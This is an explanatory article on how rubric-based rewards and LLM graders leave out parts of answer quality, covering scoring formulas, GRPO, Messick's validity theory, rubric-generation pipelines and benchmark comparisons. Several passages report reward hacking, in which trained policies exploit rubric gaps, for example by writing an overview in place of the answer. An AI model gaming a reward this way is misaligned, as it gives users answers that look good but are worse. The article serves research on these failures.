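# Construct underrepresentation in rubric-based reward models and LLM grading

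## What rubric scoring is and what construct underrepresentation means

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where *construct* means the quality or ability a score is meant to reflect. A driving test held in an empty car park would underrepresent driving, however carefully the examiner marked it, because it involves no other traffic. The same problem can occur when a language model marks another model's answers against a list of criteria, a method AI developers now use both to train models and to evaluate them.

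A list of this kind is a *rubric*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the response. Rubrics for training are often atomic, or close to it, because yes-or-no verdicts are easy to collect from a model and to add up.

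### How criteria become a number

A lot of later work builds on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, which is positive for things a good response does and negative for things it should avoid.

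The *grader*, usually a language model, reads the conversation, the response and a criterion, and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reprints the original instructions to the grader. Under these instructions, "true" on a criterion with a negative weight means that the fault is present, so a good response gets "false" on "Is overly verbose". A criterion with several parts is true only if all the parts hold. Studies differ in how many criteria they give the grader at once. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, sent each criterion in a separate request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) submitted the whole rubric in one call.

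The verdicts then go into a weighted total. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, write out the HealthBench rule. If a rubric has *k* criteria with weights *w*, and the verdict *g* is 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of a response is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, g_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points the response received, including any negative ones. The denominator is the most points it could have received. A perfect response therefore scores 1, and a bad one can score below 0.

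*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with a case from HealthBench. A clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives +10 for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The response mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never said to call anyone. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score to the range from 0 to 1, so this one becomes 0. Akyürek and colleagues average over all prompts first and replace only a negative average with 0, so a dangerous answer can still lower a model's mean.

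Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that never leaves the range from 0 to 1, because it pays the response for each bad thing it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-g_i)}{\sum_{i} |w_i|}$$

Akyürek and colleagues write the same expression in a different form, call it the "min-normalized" score, and use it to compare categories of criteria. Both forms add up points, so points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory and instead counts a case as covered only when the response passes a threshold.

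### The total as reward and as measurement

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the *policy*) produces responses, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned the higher numbers. When the number is a rubric total, it is a *rubric reward*. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and which is the most common optimiser in the table of methods that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compiled. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

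$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the *advantage*, applies to every token of response *j*. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. An older method, PPO, needed a second large model to predict the expected reward; GRPO uses the group average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison among several answers to a single question.

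For a given prompt, the two formulas above differ only by a fixed scale factor and shift, and GRPO's subtraction and division remove both. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect the advantages unless someone clips the scores. More importantly here, only differences in the total score can produce an advantage. If sixteen responses to a prompt vary in some respect that no criterion covers, training gets no direct signal from that variation, and the policy can drift in that respect as a side effect of learning the features the rubric does reward.

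*Model-graded evaluation* uses the same total as a measurement. The model under test stays fixed, a grader scores its responses to a set of prompts, and the average becomes the model's result. For example, Akyürek and colleagues report top averages of 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on the full PRBench. Normalisation does matter here, because averages over prompts with different rubrics depend on how the scores were scaled. Some tools serve both purposes. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, also uses its normalised evaluation score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

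### Training beyond checkable answers

Reinforcement learning of this sort first worked well where a program could check the result, for example by comparing a numerical answer in mathematics or running a test suite in coding. A program can't check medical advice this way. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed using a rubric instead. They pointed out that the checkable case is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer", and a weight of 1. Adding criteria extends the same method to questions where quality depends on several things.

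The researchers assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had language models write a rubric for each prompt from its reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each tagged by the generating model as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers converted these tags to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They worded pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so every weight is above zero. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the 16 responses it produced for each prompt.

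Compared with a policy trained on a bare rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method gained up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This method gave the grader the whole rubric and had it return one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues remark that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle. HealthBench is itself a rubric benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini both graded it and supplied the training reward, so part of the 31% may be skill at satisfying rubrics as that grader applies them. The GPQA gain is smaller but is better evidence that the policy learned more than how to pass a rubric, because GPQA questions have right answers.

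### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Testers' terms for these doubts come from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two major threats to the meaning of a score. In *construct underrepresentation*, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, it is too broad, and scores vary with things outside the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard reading passages, which lower the scores of weak readers who know the subject. Irrelevant features can also raise scores, as when a clue in the wording lets people answer correctly without the knowledge. Messick specifies that this variance is reliable rather than random noise, so averaging over more graders or more prompts will not remove it.

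Length is an obvious possible source of irrelevant variance in rubric scoring, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts for response length before averaging its grades. But whether length is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematics, for example, is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct of mathematical competence. Similarly, if a good medical answer must be short enough for a worried patient to use, a rubric without a criterion for concision underrepresents quality. Until someone defines what the score should mean, the same long response can be evidence of either irrelevant variance or construct underrepresentation.

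Messick writes that "both threats are operative in all assessments," including those designed to be complete. The experts who wrote the PRBench rubrics were told to make the criteria collectively exhaustive, covering every aspect of a perfect response. Other experts then reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them, but they were judging whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well made, so the figure doesn't measure what the rubrics omit. If Messick is right, an auditor can assume that something is missing and focus on finding what it is and how much it matters.

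Messick's definitions allow his theory about examinees to be applied to text from a language model. He uses "score" for any summary of consistencies in performance, including ratings of portfolios and work samples, and the attributes scored may belong to objects as well as people. One of his examples is the quality of artistic products. A model's response is a product in this sense, so scoring it does not require assuming that the model resembles a student. When the total score is used as a reward, it needs to reflect the quality of the response being scored. Evaluating a model also requires an inference from the sampled responses to what the model will do on other prompts, much as a teacher infers a pupil's ability from a portfolio.

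Messick treats validity as a property of what a score means and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. Defending a score therefore takes evidence and argument for a particular use, an approach Michael Kane worked out in more detail. A rubric may be good enough for ranking models that never trained on it and still be a poor reward. When Messick discusses harm from underrepresentation, he is concerned with people who score too low because the test gave them no chance to show what they can do. When a rubric is used as a reward, responses that score too high are the more pressing problem.

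### Two answers about two medicines

In this invented example, a patient with a sore back asks whether ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen) are safe to take together, and how much to take. The rubric has five criteria, all with positive weights, and the policy has produced two answers.

The long answer is 400 words under neat headings and mentions everything in the rubric. It also gives the daily maximum for paracetamol as 8 grams, which is twice the usual adult maximum and can cause serious liver damage. The short answer is 90 words and gives the correct maximum of 4 grams, but does not mention when to see a doctor.

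| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take the two medicines together | +6 | met | met |
| Gives a daily maximum for paracetamol | +5 | met | met |
| Names a group who should avoid ibuprofen, such as people with stomach ulcers | +4 | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor about the pain | +3 | met | not met |
| Advises taking ibuprofen with food | +2 | met | met |
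| **Total** | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The long answer scores higher, even though its false dose makes it dangerous. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation 0.075, so the long answer gets an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. Training would push the policy towards the long answer, and in a model-graded evaluation that answer would raise the model's average score.

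"Met" is the correct verdict on the dose criterion, because the criterion only requires an answer to give a maximum and the long answer gives one. No criterion covers whether that figure is correct. This is a *rubric omission*, a part of the construct that no criterion covers or that carries almost no weight.

Suppose the rubric had a sixth criterion, "States a dose above the safe maximum", with a weight of −10. An accurate grader marks it true of the long answer, whose score drops to 10/20 = 0.50, well below the short answer's 0.85. (With the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, the scores are 0.67 and 0.90, in the same order.) But a careless grader might overlook the 8 grams and mark the criterion false. The long answer then scores 1.00 again, this time because of *grader error*, a verdict that misapplies a criterion the rubric does contain. The false dose and the final score are the same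 as when the criterion was missing, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two faults. Someone has to check the verdicts against the criteria and ask whether a perfect grader would have given the same ones.

The size of the weight also matters, because including a criterion that can never affect which answer wins is little better than leaving it out. If the sixth criterion had a weight of −1 instead of −10, the long answer would score 0.95 and still win, even if the grader judged every criterion correctly. The order changes only if the penalty exceeds 3 points, the value of the advice about seeing a doctor.

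The two faults can be hard to tell apart. A grader with medical knowledge might read the dose criterion as "gives the *correct* daily maximum" and withhold credit. The outcome would be better, but it would depend on a word that is not in the rubric, and another grader could just as reasonably read the criterion literally. Stating the figure in the criterion removes this ambiguity. For example, one of the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print requires a response about a patient with severe acidosis to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A response that recommended the right amount but made a false claim about bicarbonate's effect on potassium would still lose nothing under that rubric.

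Both faults occur in practice. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a grader error called "vacuous credit", in which graders give high marks on a criterion even though the response lacks the information it requires. Mahmoud and colleagues base their analysis on the distinction between grader error, which they call *verifier failure*, and what the rubric leaves out, which they call *rubric-design limitations*. They found that even with a strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The distinction determines whether a better grader is worth paying for. A better grader would have caught the 8 grams under the six-criterion rubric, but under the five-criterion rubric it could only confirm more accurately that the long answer deserves full marks.

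## How parts of the target drop out when a rubric is written

The five-criterion rubric for the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol had no criterion for whether the stated dose was correct. Even a careful author can easily make this kind of mistake, because writing a rubric means reducing a broad idea of a good answer to a short list of things a grader can look for. Parts of the idea drop out in six common ways, and several can affect the same rubric. All six occur with human authors, but they are easier to observe when a language model writes the rubric, because the model works from written instructions that anyone can inspect.

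### Listing what to include is easier than listing what can go wrong

A rubric's author can write down most of what a good answer about paracetamol should contain, such as the daily maximum, the gap between doses, and the people who should avoid it. The ways to get the answer wrong are much harder to list. A response might give the daily maximum as 6 or 8 grams, or confuse the adult dose with a child's. It might give the right dose but add that exceeding it for a few days is harmless. It might also bury the dose under ten paragraphs of background, or sound certain about something doctors dispute.

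Mahmoud and colleagues make this argument about rubric rewards in general. They distinguish *presence criteria*, which reward a response for containing something, from *absence criteria*, which check that its content is true or penalise something undesirable. To measure the balance between the two, they took 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large machine-generated collection built for training. A language model classified each criterion by what the grader has to check. They also classified HealthBench's physician-written criteria in the same way.

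| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists several items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Makes a specific assertion | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |
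| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Part of the 90.2% still depends on truth, since nearly half the weight is on specific assertions, each of which tests one fact. One criterion, for example, requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, so a response that states the opposite fails it. But the rubric does not penalize a false claim about anything it does not mention. The classifier's finer distinctions look unreliable. The HealthBench example for listing several items is a criterion about explaining that two skin conditions share features, which reads more like a specific assertion. Confusing one kind of presence criterion with another does not change the totals, so the overall imbalance is better supported than the individual rows.

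An author can try to cover every error with one general criterion. One such criterion in the same census reads, "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions." This puts accuracy into the rubric, so the endless variety of errors is not a sufficient reason to leave accuracy out. But because the verdict is yes or no, a response with ten errors loses no more points than a response with one. Applying this criterion also requires medical knowledge, whereas a grader can check most presence criteria by comparing the response with the words of the criterion.

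### Authors favour what a grader can check

That difference in difficulty affects which criteria people are willing to write. Gunjal and colleagues want graders to be able to assess every criterion in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge. "Recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate" meets this requirement, unlike "The reasoning behind the treatment is sound." Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, prefer requirements that are easy to verify because wrongly giving credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than wrongly withholding it. In one of the prompts for RubricHub, Li and colleagues forbid subjective terms such as "better flow" and ask for concrete checks, such as whether the response follows a particular format exactly.

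RubricHub also dropped a whole class of criteria for this reason. Li and colleagues wrote a separate prompt to generate criteria with negative weights, which penalize faults in a response. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with and without these criteria. The model scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without them. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria, and they chose to use only positive weights.

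The decision is defensible, because penalizing the wrong responses trains the policy badly. But it avoids grader error by leaving the faults out of the rubric. HealthBench is also a limited test of this tradeoff. About three quarters of its own weight rewards what a response includes, so a policy that became more complete and slightly less accurate could still score higher. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this grader applied the penalties badly, but it is weaker evidence on whether the faults they covered were safe to ignore.

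### Criteria inherit the limits of their source

A rubric author usually works from the prompt, a reference answer, a set of responses or professional guidelines. To test what a reference answer contributes, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated on 1,000 others. The policy scored 35.9% when the rubric generator had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. References help, probably because they supply facts that the generator would otherwise have to recall.

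A reference is still only one good answer. If it never mentions alcohol, a rubric drawn from it may well omit alcohol too. A good reference contains no wrong doses, so nothing in it suggests a criterion that penalizes them. Accidental features of the reference can also turn into requirements. One sample rubric in RubricHub is for a puzzle about the number of possible outcomes when someone flips two of 26 cards, where the correct option is 650. It awards 6 points for also mentioning the count of 325 unordered pairs, "even if later rejected", so a direct and correct solution loses those points. Presumably some reference answer included that count.

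Preference pairs are limited in a different way, because they don't show the rubric's author what both responses leave out. The author compares a better response with a worse one and writes down what separates them. If only the better response asks whether the patient has liver disease, the author can write the criterion "Asks about liver disease before giving a maximum dose", but if neither asks, the comparison won't suggest it. The criteria also reflect the preferences of whoever ranked the responses. If the ranker likes long answers, the visible differences between the paired responses will mostly be extra content.

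### Some qualities belong to the whole response

RubricHub prints the full rubric for a question from a patient who asks why, some weeks after ankle surgery, their foot turns red when it rests on the floor. It has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Most are sensible individually. They cover blood pooling under gravity, the effect of the cast on the calf muscles, warning signs of a clot and the benefits of physiotherapy. But a patient given an answer covering all 30 might struggle to find the main message, which is that this is common after surgery and that certain signs would make it urgent.

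The rubric gives 6 points for clear organisation and 7 for plain language, but it has no criterion for proportion, meaning whether the length suits the question and whether the important points get the most space. Proportion is a relation between the parts of an answer, so a criterion that covers only one part can't measure it. Coherence has the same problem, since two statements can each meet their own criterion and still make little sense together. Shan and Shao describe the trade-off between binary checklists, which are easy to aggregate but coarse, and free-text critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

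Rubric writers can, however, include items about the response as a whole. Viswanathan and colleagues print a five-item checklist for a question about how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects command of a fire service incident. The response should explain the effects, flow logically, cover several effects, leave out irrelevant material, and be concise. Three of the five items concern the whole response, so a rubric that splits quality into items can still cover such qualities. The checklist has no item on whether the stated effects are true.

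### Criteria that do not separate today's responses

Suppose a rubric author samples four answers about paracetamol and all of them give the correct maximum of 4 grams. The criterion "States a dose above the safe maximum" then gets the same verdict for every answer, so it doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO or the ranking in an evaluation. An author who wants every criterion to be worth grading will delete it. The author would delete "Asks about liver disease" for the same reason if none of the four answers asked about it.

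This argument is correct about the four answers, but training changes the policy. If later responses begin to give wrong doses, the deleted criterion would have separated them from correct ones, and without it the rubric does not penalize the error. In model-graded evaluation, deleting criteria that every response fails also raises every model's score and hides a weakness they all share. A criterion can therefore be worth keeping as a safeguard even when it does not help rank the current responses.

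### A listed criterion can weigh almost nothing

In the rubric for the red foot, the weights run only from 5 to 10. No criterion can count more than twice as much as another, so a topic's share of the score depends largely on how many criteria mention it. Four criteria, worth 38 points together, reward some version of the explanation that gravity makes blood pool in the foot. Only one criterion, worth 8 points (3.5% of the total), is purely about avoiding harm. It requires that the response not contradict the surgeon's instructions or suggest ignoring worsening symptoms or skipping medical review. Another criterion gives 8 points for ending with a disclaimer that contains the sentence "I am an AI assistant".

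On those two lines alone, a response with both harmful advice and the disclaimer scores the same as a response with neither. An auditor who asked only whether the rubric covers harmful advice would answer yes. Category labels can have a similar effect. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, tagging an Essential criterion as Optional cuts its weight by 70%.

### Where the routes enter three generation pipelines

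RubricHub contains rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Li and colleagues generate each rubric in three stages. In the first, a language model receives the prompt, a reference answer and a set of design rules, and writes 3 to 25 weighted criteria. The rules call for safety cautions and for requirements that the user left implicit. They also call for criteria that would "recreate the strengths" of the reference answer, which carries the reference's limits into the rubric. Another rule requires each criterion to cover one minimal dimension that a grader can verify directly, and discourages criteria that are hard to check or that concern the whole response.

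Next, Li and colleagues merge rubrics from several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This should close some gaps, because one model's rubric may include a requirement that another's omits. But the merging model is allowed to combine two criteria only when their meaning is identical, and it keeps the higher weight when their weights differ. Near-duplicates therefore remain, and topics that more than one model included make up more of the total weight than topics that only one included. This probably explains some of the repetition about pooling blood.

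In the last stage, called difficulty evolution, a model compares two responses that already score well and writes stricter criteria that, ideally, the better response passes and the other fails. The instructions rule out easy criteria that both responses satisfy, so this stage introduces the preference for criteria that separate current responses. Because the stage only adds criteria, an important one that both responses pass stays in the rubric if an earlier stage wrote it, though it makes up a smaller share of the total. If no earlier stage wrote it, the instructions keep the model from adding it here.

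The last five criteria for the red foot look like products of this stage. They require the exact phrase "dependent rubor", the exact term "vasomotor instability", the fixed disclaimer, a heading titled "What to Expect Next" and a numbered list of warnings with bold headings. Together they are worth 42 points, over five times as much as the line about harmful advice. Li and colleagues report that even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 on their rubrics, which they take as evidence of room for improvement. Models may be losing some of those marks for omitting phrases and headings that a sensible writer would not think to include.

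Some evidence also favours the pipeline. Training on rubrics from a single model, with none of these stages, gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Each stage raised the score, which reached 66.2 with the full pipeline. Li and colleagues also report that HealthBench's separate scores for accuracy, completeness and communication rose together during training. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria independently, so the gains show that the generated rubrics captured much of what physicians ask for, but they can't reveal an omission that both sets of rubrics share.

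*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from prompts with a preferred and a rejected response, or sometimes a longer ranked list. For some datasets, the ranking comes from existing scores or from programs that check whether a response followed instructions. For the medical and science prompts, Liu and colleagues sample responses from several open models and use two reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer, to choose the best and the worst. If the reward models fail to detect a quality that matters, it can also be missing from the medical criteria derived from their choices.

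In OpenRubrics, a language model reads the prompt, the responses and their ranking, and writes two kinds of criteria. *Hard rules* cover explicit demands in the prompt, such as a word limit. *Principles* cover implicit qualities, such as sound reasoning, that seem to explain the ranking. Because the task is to find differences, the model may omit qualities that all the responses share or lack. Unlike RubricHub, OpenRubrics has no numerical weights. A judge reads the whole rubric and picks the better response, so a criterion can still have very little effect on the choice, but readers can't see this from the rubric.

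Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. The same language model judges the responses again using the new rubric, and they discard the rubric if it reproduces less than half of the original rankings. When there are only two responses, the rubric has to get that one comparison right. This removes rubrics that favour the wrong responses, but it is a weak test of coverage. Suppose the preferred answer on paracetamol is better because it gives the correct dose, warns about alcohol and is easier to read. A rubric that mentions only the alcohol warning would reproduce the ranking and pass. Finally, they train a smaller model on the surviving rubrics to write new ones from the prompt alone, and it can learn only from the kinds of criteria those rubrics contain.

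Of the three methods, the checklist method of Viswanathan and colleagues deals most directly with what can go wrong, because it starts from failures. They sample responses of varying quality from four small Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). A larger Qwen model reads these and lists all the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. This widens the search for failures, but because the examples come from weak models, they are less likely to include errors that only a capable model makes, such as a fluent, plausible account of a false mechanism.

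The researchers compared these failure-based checklists with ones extracted directly from the instruction. When they rated the checklists for a sample of 50 instructions by hand, the failure-based ones scored higher for comprehensiveness, at 82.0 against 74.0. When GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 instructions, they scored lower, at 64.8 against 69.2. The researchers and GPT-4o both preferred the failure-based checklists overall, and training on them gave better results on two of three instruction-following benchmarks. The failure-based checklists therefore seem to be better for training, but it is uncertain whether they leave out less.

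With early versions of the checklists, some policies learned to produce a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100: the response should address the request directly, without off-topic material, and suit the context in tone. This restores two qualities of the whole response that the early checklists lacked. Before training, they also keep only the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. This removes no criteria, but a requirement on which the two responses in most pairs score alike has less influence on what the policy learns.

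The checklist method remains weak on safety. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two responses, it was right on 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for a leading reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not design the method as a substitute for safety training. A user's instruction rarely mentions the harm that following it could cause, so a checklist built around the instruction easily leaves that harm out.

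### Generated rubrics compared with human ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated rubrics miss. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, favouring hard cases, such as pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists into a rubric of 2 to 10 items. Language models then chose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated themselves, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

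| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven judges, replacing the model's rubric with the human one added 22 to 28 percentage points. The judge was the same in both conditions, so the gain comes from the criteria. Generating more rubrics did not help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubrics.

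Zhang and colleagues also matched generated criteria against human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method with the highest recovery starts from general criteria that people had chosen. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. They call this share the hallucination rate, but that name is too strong because some of the unmatched criteria may be good. The annotators wrote down only essential conditions, and the senior reviewer kept only criteria that both annotators supported.

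Two of their examples show what the models left out. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into its MongoDB equivalent and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires the response to admit that this is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The generated rubric asks for particular software libraries and design patterns. It therefore favours a partial converter that claims to be complete over an honest answer with a limited scope. In the other, a user asks what 120,000 will come to in savings after 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it, while the generated one checks the arithmetic on an assumed rate. (Some users might prefer an answer that states an assumption and does the calculation, so the human rubric also reflects a decision about what counts as good.)

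The largest gap was in safety. With generated rubrics, the judges were right on 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while human rubrics raised accuracy to at least 88%. Only about 80 pairs tested safety, so the exact figures are uncertain, but results below chance still suggest that the generated criteria led the judges to choose the wrong response. Zhang and colleagues explain that the human rubrics state when a refusal is correct and the generated ones usually do not. A rubric that rewards completeness will then give a higher score to the response that complies.

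These figures probably overstate the gap for ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead superficial judges. The judges they tested also predate the leading models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the human rubrics' yes-or-no criteria favour what can be verified over nuance, particularly in creative writing.

The RubricBench results also seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose policy did about as well with generated rubrics (35.9%) as with the physicians' rubrics (34.8%). This may be partly because Gunjal and colleagues gave the generator a reference answer, whereas the models in RubricBench had to infer the requirements from the instruction alone. Gunjal and colleagues also measured a trained policy's average quality, while RubricBench tests a judge on pairs chosen to be difficult. A generated rubric could match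 a human one on the average prompt and still omit the requirement that decides a hard case.

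## What happens to an omitted part when the score is optimised

The effect of leaving something out of a rubric depends on how people use the score. A rubric that omits half of what makes an answer good can still rank answers almost correctly, but training a policy on it may make the policy worse at the missing half. Two simple calculations explain the difference, and schools have had the same problem with tests.

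### Measuring with half of the construct

Suppose the quality of a medical answer is A + B, where A is how well the answer covers the right topics and B is how accurate it is. The rubric scores only A. Across the responses an evaluator has collected, both parts have a variance of 1, and their correlation is *r*. The correlation between the rubric score and quality is then

$$\mathrm{corr}(A,\,A+B) = \frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+2r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

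If *r* is 0.8, the correlation is 0.95. Even if A and B were unrelated, it would be 0.71. A high *r* is plausible, since a model with more medical knowledge will usually do better on both parts. An evaluator who compared the rubric with expert ratings would then find close agreement and could easily conclude that the rubric omitted nothing important.

The rubric also works well for choosing among existing responses. If A and B follow a joint normal distribution, a response that is one unit above average on A is, on average, *r* units above average on B. The best of 16 responses on A will be about 1.77 units above average on A. With *r* = 0.8, its expected B is 1.41 units above average, so quality rises by 3.18. Choosing the best of the 16 by quality itself would raise quality by 3.35. Leaving accuracy out of the rubric therefore reduces the gain by only about 5%, and accuracy still improves.

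All of this depends on *r*, which describes a relationship in the responses the policy produced before training. Picking from a fixed set of responses doesn't change that relationship, but training can, because it changes how the policy writes.

### Training on half of the construct

Now suppose the policy has to divide a limited resource, such as answer length or the capacity of a small model, between the two parts. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of A and B that the policy delivers, with *a*² + *b*² no greater than 1. Because of the squares, each further gain in one part uses more of the resource than the last. The table shows a policy rewarded only for *a*.

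| Stage of training | *a* | *b* | Rubric score (*a*) | Quality (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| End | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the start, 0.4² + 0.4² is only 0.32, so the policy has budget left to improve both parts, and better recall of medical facts might well improve both. By the middle row the policy has used the whole budget. After that, *a* can grow only if *b* shrinks, and raising the score by the last 0.2 points lowers *b* by 0.6. The best quality this budget allows is 1.41, with *a* and *b* both about 0.71, so the middle row is almost ideal, but a developer watching only the score would have no reason to stop there.

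Training on half of the construct still raised the policy's quality from 0.8 to 1.0. But if the policy had started at *a* = *b* = 0.6, with a quality of 1.2, the same training would have made it worse. Whether a rubric helps or harms a policy can therefore depend on how good the policy already is.

An incomplete rubric is most likely to help when the same improvement serves both the scored and omitted parts, or when training stops before the parts compete. Li and colleagues found that HealthBench accuracy, completeness and communication rose together during training. This fits a policy with budget to spare, but it doesn't show how long the three would have kept rising together. Whether an incomplete rubric helps also depends on how far the omitted part can fall. In the table, *b* can't go below zero, but accuracy can, because an answer with a dangerous dose is worse than one with no dose.

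### The general results

Economists worked on this problem long before anyone trained a large language model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission α on measured output. The worker dislikes both effort and risk, and the measurement contains normally distributed noise. When the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best commission is

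$$\alpha_1 = \frac{V_1 - V_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\,\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. ρ is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in measuring task 1. When the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the value of the unmeasured task lowers the commission the employer should pay and can reduce it to zero. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a higher commission.

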